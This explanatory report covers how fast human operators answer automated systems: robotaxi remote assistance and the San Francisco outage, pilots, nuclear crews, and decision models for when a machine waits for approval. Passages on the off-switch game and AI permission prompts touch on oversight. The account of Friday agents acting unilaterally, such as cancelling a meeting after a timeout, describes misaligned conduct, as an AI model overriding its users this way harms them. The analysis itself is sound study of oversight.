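Suppose one operator helps 30 vehicles. Each vehicle asks for help once every half hour on average, and each answer takes 45 seconds. The operator then gets one request a minute and is busy 75 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random, and most answers are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution), the average time from a request to the end of the answer is:

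time to answer = 1 / (answers possible per minute − requests per minute)

The operator can answer 1.33 requests a minute, so the result is 1 / (1.33 − 1) = 3 minutes. The vehicle spends 2.25 of those minutes waiting for the operator, even though the operator is idle a quarter of the time. This happens because requests sometimes come close together, and the operator can't use earlier idle time to answer them.

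The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many vehicles are already waiting. That is pessimistic for a small fleet, because a vehicle stopped and waiting doesn't run into new problems. The last column of the table corrects for this by counting the half hour only while a vehicle is driving.

| Requests | Load on the operator | Time to answer | If waiting vehicles make no new requests |
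|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 3 min | 2.1 min |
| 20% more | 90% | 7.5 min | 2.8 min |
| 40% more | 105% | The queue never clears | 3.8 min |

With the correction, the queue levels off even when requests rise 40 percent, but an average of 4.5 of the 30 vehicles are then out of action. The simple fan-out formula would allow 41 vehicles in this example (30 / 0.75 + 1). The operator would then have no spare time, and any cluster of requests would leave vehicles waiting.

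Sharing operators shortens the wait dramatically. If 70 operators answered requests from 2,100 such vehicles in a single queue, a vehicle would wait less than a tenth of a second for a free operator at 75 percent load, and about 2 seconds at 90 percent. The drawback is that waiting times give little warning of trouble. They stay close to zero until the operators are almost fully busy, and above 100 percent they keep growing:

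wait for a new request ≈ (load − 1) × time since the overload began

An hour at 105 percent load produces a 3-minute wait, and an hour at 150 percent produces a 30-minute wait. If the load then fell back to 75 percent, operators would need another two hours to clear the 30-minute backlog.

A single operator and a shared pool can both manage when vehicles run into trouble independently, but a large pool copes badly when one event causes hundreds of vehicles to request the same help at once.

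### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their driverless vehicles. The companies described broadly similar systems. The vehicle drives itself and asks for advice in unusual situations, such as a blocked road. A staff member looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software checks whether the suggestion is safe before following it. Tesla described an exception in which its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

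Waymo, the largest American operator, gave the most figures. According to its letter, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The average time between a request and the agent's advice is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving while it waits if it can, and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

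An average of a few seconds is fast for someone who has just begun looking at an unfamiliar street. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with traffic clips, people needed about 7 seconds just to count the cars around them. An agent can probably answer a narrow question, such as whether a traffic light is working, much faster, but a fast answer to a broader question may miss something. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites one such failure. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information, and the car's own checks did not prevent this.

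None of the seven companies revealed how often its vehicles ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the staff are, even if they know the number of agents. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 140 requests a minute. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 400 miles a minute, so the agents could keep up even if the cars asked for help every 3 miles. The cars may need help far less often, with most agents idle as a reserve.

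Markey's office also criticises the signal delay between vehicles and staff, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way in normal conditions. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters much less for staff who only give advice. Waymo's signals take 150 milliseconds one way to or from its American centres and 250 milliseconds to or from those in the Philippines, so a round trip to the Philippines takes a fifth of a second longer. Agents take many times longer than that to think, and a queue can add minutes.

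The companies' plans for when staff do not respond vary in detail. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says that a lack of response should not affect safety, because the lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox says in its reply that it keeps a queue from forming by tracking how busy its staff are and, if necessary, bringing in more of them or making fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road reduces fare income, but it works even when no more staff can be found.

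Waymo's agents don't watch cars continuously, so they avoid the vigilance problem of Level 2 drivers. But they can't help with a silent failure, because a car that doesn't detect its own mistake sends no request.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion.

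Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose well above normal and agents began to take longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

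Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company classifies as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the figure overstates how often cars were waiting for an agent at a dark signal.

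One would expect a large shared pool of agents to become overloaded suddenly, as this one did after five calm hours. Only Waymo has the actual figures, so a rough calculation has to rest on three guesses: that 70 agents were on duty in December as well, that they were normally busy 75 percent of the time, and that each answer took 45 seconds. They could then have handled about 23 extra requests a minute. If most of the 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 5:55 pm, the cars crossed about 20 dark signals a minute on average, so asking at every crossing would have used nearly all the spare capacity. Waymo says the cars asked only occasionally, so the overload probably involved a sharp peak in the evening, slower answers, or a shortage of agents with the right certification.

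*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A backlog that was slow to clear would explain this, although Waymo was also moving its cars back to their depots through the same streets. The agency believes its count is far too low because staff were too busy with the emergency to record everything.

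A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked access to the burning substation that had caused the power cut, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get through. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

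A backup is of little use in an emergency if the same event overloads both it and the main system. The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but the surge slowed it down too. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that at a hearing in March 2026 Waymo gave the same explanation for both delays.

Answering requests in order of arrival can also be inefficient. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. If an agent clears a car in the middle of such a jam, that car still can't move until the one in front does. The ordinary queueing formula doesn't account for this because it treats each request as independent.

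Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports this, since each car was following a cautious rule that had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule became harmful when so many cars applied it at once, and only the company could see that. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. If the load was 150 percent throughout that time, a car that requested help at 5:55 pm would have waited about 27 minutes.

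Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can step in before a long queue forms. The company can now also mark an area as having a power cut, which lets cars cross dark junctions with fewer requests. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, this second change moves more of these crossings from level 5, where the car needs approval, to level 7 or above. It reduces waiting but removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge such junctions well enough by themselves.

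The second change applies only to power cuts. An earthquake could also block roads and damage the phone network, so cars would need help with different problems over a worse connection. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. SFMTA wants California to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city.

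## Response times of pilots and power plant operators

Airline pilots and nuclear power plant operators can start a rehearsed response within seconds, but working out what has gone wrong can take them many minutes. They supervise machines professionally, practise emergencies in simulators, follow written procedures and rarely work alone, so one would expect them to respond faster and more reliably than a driver who is reading.

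### Five seconds to climb or descend

TCAS, the last safeguard against mid-air collisions, tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as to climb, descend or level off. The pilot doesn't have to diagnose anything, because the computer has already chosen the manoeuvre.

According to an FAA booklet on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the computer's calculations assume that the pilot begins to manoeuvre within 5 seconds of a first advisory and accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) a minute. If the computer then changes the advisory, the pilot is assumed to respond within 2.5 seconds and accelerate at 0.35 g to 2,500 feet a minute. The shorter time is plausible because the pilot is already flying the first manoeuvre.

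The first advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, depending on altitude. A level aircraft accelerating at 0.25 g takes 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, and then gains 25 feet every second. The table shows how much height it has gained by the time the aircraft are closest.

| Advisory comes this long before the closest point | Pilot responds after 5 s | Pilot responds after 10 s |
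|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 211 ft | 86 ft |
| 25 s | 461 ft | 336 ft |
| 35 s | 711 ft | 586 ft |

The slower response always reduces the height the aircraft gains by 125 feet. With 15 seconds of warning, that is more than half of the height it would otherwise have gained.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined pilots' responses in a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Among the responses they could assess, only 38 percent of aircraft had the required vertical speed after 8 seconds. When advisories lasted at least 12 seconds, 55 percent of aircraft had the required speed after 12 seconds.

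The 8-second test is unfair to some pilots. A pilot who is descending when told to climb, and who reacts after exactly 5 seconds, has only 3 seconds to reverse direction. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore also used a method that allows for the 5-second reaction and the limit on acceleration. By this method, 55 percent of pilots complied after 8 seconds and 54 percent after 12. Another 31 percent were moving the right way after 8 seconds, but too weakly.

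Pilots complied least with advisories to climb or descend. Compliance never exceeded 33 percent by either method, even after 16 seconds. Slow reactions alone can't explain this, because a pilot who was merely late should have complied by then. However, the 16-second sample leaves out advisories that ended sooner, perhaps because the pilot had responded well.

Changed advisories matter more, because they can mean that the first manoeuvre isn't working. Most of the 169 changes in the recordings only relaxed the original instruction, but 29 required a climb or descent. By the stricter method, only 9 pilots in those 29 cases were following the new advisory correctly after 8 seconds, which is more than three times the assumed reaction time.

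The radar data were updated only every 4 seconds, so the recordings don't show exactly when a pilot reacted. They also don't show why pilots failed to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude as well as at low altitude, where pilots are commonly believed to ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft.

Blajev and Drozdowski estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS still reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 5. Better compliance would reduce the risk further.

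### A stall the pilots did not expect

Pilots who are surprised can get a response wrong even if they have just practised it. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* with 20 airline pilots who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. The emergency was a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

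The pilots first practised recovering from eight unusual situations in a moving simulator, including four stalls. They then faced the same new stall twice. Each time, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 seconds while the simulator secretly adjusted the controls to raise the nose. In one version, the experimenters had told the pilots to expect a stall. In the other, the pilots thought they were about to experience an illusion of tilting, and were reading a sickness scale next to the throttles when the stall began. The order of the two versions varied so that practice would not favour either.

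Landman and colleagues scored pilots on four parts of the recovery procedure, including switching off the automatic throttle first and starting with a push on the control column. Surprised pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure. They had practised it shortly before, so they had probably not forgotten it. Landman and colleagues think that a surprised pilot must make a mental effort to correct a mistaken understanding of the situation before recalling the right procedure. Some of the difference may be because the surprised pilots were looking away from their instruments.

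Pilots also took longer to respond to unexpected events in an experiment by Casner and colleagues, cited by Landman and colleagues. In a small study described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Another article from the Flight Safety Foundation cites research suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, six times the reaction time assumed for TCAS.

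Valerie Gawron, a researcher at the American research organisation MITRE, says the aviation industry has never had broad measurements of how pilots respond to safety problems on commercial flights. Designers have relied on estimates and rules of thumb instead.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing relied on one such assumption when it assessed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new function, MCAS, which could push the nose down by turning the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail), an adjustment known as trimming. To activate, MCAS needed only one of the two sensors to show that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

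Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, pilots would easily recognise the movement and take "immediate action" to trim the aircraft back, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cut-out switches. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

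In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after take-off. The first nose-down movement lasted 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed the nose back up. About 5 seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were extended, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but towards the end only partly. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

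These pilots repeatedly made the rehearsed response of trimming against an unwanted movement, but they didn't identify the cause and turn off the electric trim. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with the cut-out switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for good. That flight landed safely, so a crew could solve the problem in the air, but Boeing had counted on every crew to do so.

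After the accident, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the fault and include an instruction to leave the cut-out switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the same kind of fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The captain began to counter the first trim movement about 12 seconds after it started. After a second movement, the crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim moved again, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

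Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser movement and its direct effects. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to decide which problem to deal with first. The captain who landed safely said his crew had gone through three checklists.

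The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how so many alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop standards for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, later made pilot response time one of twelve topics in a review of the accidents' lessons.

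### Thirty minutes without the operators

Nuclear regulators make a much more cautious assumption about operators. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that when a fault develops quickly, safety systems should start automatically and the plant should not need any human action for about the first 30 minutes. For example, it should have enough cooling water that nobody has to start another supply early on.

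The 30 minutes are closer to a time budget than to a measured response time, so comparing them with a driver's average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would be misleading. ONR says that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of operators' response times, which would differ with the event and the plant. The reasoning is that operators are most likely to make mistakes right after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand.

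Suppose an alarm sounds 2 minutes after a fault begins. Analysts estimate that the crew will need 12 minutes to diagnose the problem and plan a response, and 5 minutes to carry it out. The crew might finish 17 minutes after the alarm, but in the safety case, the plant's formal safety argument, analysts can't assume that the crew will begin carrying out the response before 30 minutes after the alarm. The plant must therefore stay safe for at least 35 minutes after the alarm. The 30 minutes is a minimum, so if the crew were expected to need 40 minutes for diagnosis and planning, the plant would have to stay safe for at least 45.

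ONR starts timing when the operators receive the indication, while WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, starts when the fault begins. In the example, WENRA's starting point gives the crew 2 minutes less. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone has to walk to the equipment.

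The rule applies to design-basis accidents, which are the accidents a plant must be built to withstand. Analyses of more severe accidents and analyses that estimate the overall probability of an accident use realistic response times instead. Operators of existing plants can argue for earlier human action if automation isn't reasonably practicable. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

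During the half hour, operators can start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while a protection signal still requires it.

### The American standard

The United States developed more detailed timing rules. NRC's *Item B-17* explains that in 1978, existing plants relied on operators to respond to some faults. After a cooling pipe broke, for example, operators in some plants had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting water to recirculating it. The regulator wanted a criterion for when such actions had to be automatic.

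The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gave designers criteria for working out the earliest time at which a safety analysis may count on an operator's action. If the action must happen sooner, the designer must automate it or redesign the system. The conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these as simple requirements for early design work, with conservative margins.

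The criteria allow more time for rarer events, which makes sense if operators recognise familiar events faster. For a single action, the minimum is about 7 minutes after a moderately frequent event, 14 after an infrequent one and 26 after the rarest accidents. Only the last figure is close to the 30-minute rule.

The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), was reaffirmed in 2024. It also covers how plants should validate and track the response times they claim, which matters because procedures and control rooms change over a plant's life.

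### The chance that a crew has not responded

Analysts use time-reliability curves to describe how likely a crew is to be late, which a minimum time doesn't show. Each curve gives the probability that a crew has not yet responded correctly by time t. This probability starts at 100 percent and falls as time passes.

Hannaman and colleagues proposed a well-known version, the Human Cognitive Reliability model, in 1984:

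P(t) = exp{−[(t/T − γ) / η]^β}

T is the median response time, and the formula applies once t/T exceeds γ. The constants γ, η and β depend on whether the crew is carrying out a practised routine, following a procedure or working out an unfamiliar problem.

Suppose a crew following a procedure has a median response time of 5 minutes and must respond within 15. Then t/T is 3, and the constants are γ = 0.6, η = 0.601 and β = 0.9. The term in square brackets is (3 − 0.6) / 0.601 = 3.99, which becomes 3.48 when raised to the power 0.9. The probability of no response is exp(−3.48), or about 3 percent. The table compares the three kinds of task with the same median.

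| Task | γ | η | β | No response by 10 min | By 15 min | By 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised routine | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 1.8% | 0.03% | less than 1 in a billion |
| Following a procedure | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 11.8% | 3.1% | 0.07% |
| Unfamiliar problem | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 18.9% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

In all three rows, half of crews respond within 5 minutes, but the slowest crews take much longer when the problem is unfamiliar. The failure rate of less than one in a billion is not believable for people. No experiment could test it, and a crew might misread an alarm or be busy with something else.

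The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, tested the model in the late 1980s by timing trained crews in full-scale control room simulators. The results did not support three separate curves for the three kinds of task. The institute replaced them with a log-normal curve, the same shape used earlier to illustrate drivers' takeover times:

P(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how much response times vary between crews. Analysts estimate T and σ from simulator data or experts' judgement. If the median response time is 5 minutes and 15 minutes are available, the chance that a crew fails to respond in time is 1.4 percent when σ is 0.5 and 5.8 percent when σ is 0.7. Two plants with the same median response time could therefore have very different risks.

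Both curves describe crews that are responding correctly but slowly. They provide little information about a crew that has settled on the wrong diagnosis and might not correct it however long it had. ONR similarly warns inspectors that available time is never the only influence on performance. Training, procedures and the layout of the controls may matter more.

### Automating the first response

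Where people are too slow, designers usually automate the first response and leave the rest to the human. TCAS diagnoses the conflict and chooses the manoeuvre, but on most aircraft the pilot must still fly it. On the A380 and A350, Airbus automated the flying too, partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, this moves TCAS from recommending an action to carrying it out.

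*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which pilots followed the advisory from start to finish in 68 percent of runs. An automatic response increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because that manoeuvre looks dangerous, although it can be the safest one available.

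Nuclear plants do not let operators cancel a safety system that is responding correctly. This protects the plant from hasty mistakes, but only if the signal that triggers the system is right. MCAS was also an automatic response to a dangerous condition, and it acted faster than any pilot could have. On the two flights that crashed, it activated when the condition did not exist, creating an emergency that the pilots then had to diagnose.

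Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault, since their readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. The harm from a false signal also depends on how the machine responds. A crane that stops for no reason wastes a few minutes, whereas an aircraft that pushes its nose down shortly after take-off has very little height in which to recover.

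## What these times imply for a machine that waits for a human decision

Deference means waiting for a human to decide on an action before taking it. It is worthwhile when the human is likely to decide better than the machine and to answer while there is still time to act. Response times determine whether the second condition is met, and a small model shows how the two conditions trade off.

### Waiting without a deadline

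Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for permission. If the action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0, the options have these expected values:

act = E[U]

switch off = 0

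wait = E[max(U, 0)]

The last line assumes a rational human who knows U and so allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative, because the machine benefits from the human's knowledge of U and loses nothing by waiting.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the action in the bad case.

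Humans are not perfectly rational. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

Even a rational person may lack information. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person knows which version of an operating system is running, but only the assistant knows which version its file-deletion code works on. In this case, always waiting for the person's permission is not the best policy.

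The original game also has no clock. The human always answers, and the action is worth as much afterwards as before.

### Adding a deadline

Let F(D) be the probability that the human answers within D seconds, and suppose the action is worthless after that. If no answer comes, the machine does nothing and the payoff is 0. In the example, waiting is now worth 8F(D), so it is better than acting without an answer only if F(D) is above one half.

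For the log-normal takeover times used earlier, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, half of all answers arrive within 2.7 seconds. The machine should therefore wait if the time available, D, is longer than that. Waiting is worth 2.1 when D is 2 seconds and 7.2 when D is 5 seconds.

A driver's first press of the brake may not reflect a considered decision, so 2.7 seconds is optimistic. If a sound decision took a median of 7 seconds, D would have to exceed 7 seconds.

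Human error raises the threshold further. A human who decides wrongly blocks the good action, which yields 0, or allows the bad one, which costs 20. If this happens with probability e in both cases:

value of waiting = F(D) × (8 − 12e)

With an error rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 6.8F(D) and beats acting at once only if D exceeds 3.0 seconds. With an error rate of 20 percent, D must exceed 3.5 seconds. With an error rate of one in three, waiting is worth 4F(D) and cannot beat acting at once, however long the machine waits.

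Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, the human wrongly blocks the good action 27 percent of the time but allows the bad one only 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.4F(D), and D must exceed 3.7 seconds.

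The threshold also depends on how confident the machine is. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and assumes a human who makes no mistakes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Wait if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 F(D) | 1.6 s |
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 F(D) | 2.7 s |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 F(D) | 3.9 s |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 F(D) | 4.8 s |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 F(D) | 7.1 s |

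An overconfident machine will therefore act too soon. If it estimates the probability at 95 percent when the true figure is 80 percent, it will act alone whenever D is below 4.8 seconds, although it should do so only when D is no more than 2.7 seconds.

These calculations treat F as fixed, but people hurry when they have less time, as the drivers in the BMW simulator did. Response times measured without time pressure therefore understate the chance that someone will answer before a tight deadline. Hurrying may also cause more errors.

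### When the answer takes minutes

A control room crew that has to diagnose a fault needs much longer than a driver. Suppose the crew's response times are log-normal with a median of 5 minutes and a σ of 0.7, as in one of the earlier power plant examples. Suppose 40 percent of its answers are wrong when it has almost no time, and this error rate halves with every 5 minutes allowed. These error rates are invented. The payoffs are the same as before, so acting at once is still worth 4.

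| Time allowed | Chance of an answer | Error rate | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 min | 16% | 28% | 0.7 |
| 5 min | 50% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 10 min | 84% | 10% | 5.7 |
| 15 min | 94% | 5% | 7.0 |
| 30 min | 99.5% | 0.6% | 7.9 |

Waiting becomes worthwhile at about 6.6 minutes, or 5 if the crew never made mistakes. Extending the wait from 5 to 10 minutes doubles its value, because more crews answer and fewer of them are wrong, but extending it from 15 to 30 adds little. A plant designed to stay safe for half an hour without its operators gets nearly all the benefit of their judgement.

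### Approval or a timed veto

So far, silence has meant that the machine does nothing. With a timed veto, silence means that it goes ahead at D. If the action still has its full value then, the two arrangements compare as follows:

approval = 8F(D)

timed veto = 8F(D) + 4 × [1 − F(D)] = 4 + 4F(D)

The veto is better here, and it is also never worse than acting at once, since the machine can always act at the last moment. But this depends on the action being a good bet in the first place. In general:

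timed veto − approval = [1 − F(D)] × E[U]

If the action were equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, E[U] would be −5 and the ranking would reverse.

| | Approval | Timed veto |
|---|---|---|
| E[U] = 4, half of people answer in time | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| E[U] = 4, 90% answer in time | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| E[U] = −5, half answer in time | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| E[U] = −5, 90% answer in time | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The veto's advantage depends on the action's expected value at D. If delay cut the benefit in the first example from 10 to 5 but left the harm at 20, that value would be 0 and the veto would lose its advantage.

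*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a computer simulation that compared approval and veto in an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. The timed veto gave the shortest expected completion time. Letting the computer act first and inform the operator afterwards gave the lowest workload. Neither result shows which arrangement is safest, because a fast procedure with a low workload can still involve the wrong action.

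### Office agents that had to wait

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) tested this kind of reasoning on themselves and their colleagues. From June to December 2000, software agents called Fridays rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers for about ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California. One frequent decision was whether to tell the others that a user would be late. The user usually knew best but might not reply.

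In the first version, a Friday that had learned to ask its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while everyone else waited in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the Friday decided by itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

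The five-minute limit did not account for how much reply times varied. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld computer, and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. If users who have not yet replied are equally likely to do so at any moment, as the researchers' model assumed, 63 percent would answer within the limit at a workstation, 8 percent on a handheld, and 0.2 percent when deciding whether to give a talk.

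Their replacement weighed the quality of each party's decision against the growing cost of delay. For an agent that asks the user and then decides for itself at time T:

expected value = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] × [Q_agent − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_user and Q_agent are the expected values of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until t. If W(t) is always zero, Q_user is 8 and Q_agent is 4, the expression reduces to the timed veto above.

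In the model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once had a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely had a value of −277, and asking and waiting for a limited time had a value of 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had the same value as acting at once (14.6), because a slow reply would keep too many people waiting.

However, an agent should not always take the decision back. If a reply is equally likely at every moment and each minute of delay does the same harm, the agent's prospects after an hour without a reply are the same as at the start, so if waiting was right at first, it is still right. Taking over makes sense if each minute of delay does more harm than the last. It may also make sense if a long silence suggests that the user has gone home, a possibility that a model with a constant chance of reply cannot represent.

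The new agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and did not repeat the worst of the earlier mistakes. Their most common error was asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the people who judged the system had also built it, and a badly timed meeting does little harm. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't treat them as late.

### An engine failure during take-off

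If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the rule is to stop below a speed called V1 and to take off above it. Inagaki notes that pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to stop.

An aircraft accelerating at 2 m/s² takes about 5 seconds to reach V1 from 20 knots below it, and 1 second from 4 knots below. Within a few seconds, the time left therefore goes from comfortable to too short for a human to decide.

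Inagaki's model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for the different consequences of wrong and late decisions. In this model, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) summarise the principle as giving a task to automation when the human can't respond effectively within the time available.

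This conflicts with the view, common in aviation, that a human must always have final authority. One way to keep the pilot in charge is to make the decision quicker. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so Inagaki suggested displaying the instruction itself. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority switched between pilot and computer.

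### How fast people answer AI agents

AI agents that send email, edit files or run commands often ask for permission first. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 960 decisions that 80 volunteers made on such requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it has built from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

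Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The last column applies the volunteers' approval rates to the example above, where 80 percent of actions are good and acting without asking is worth 4.

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Value of waiting, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 5.1 |
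| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 5.5 |
| Restriction and full history | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 5.7 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 5.9 |

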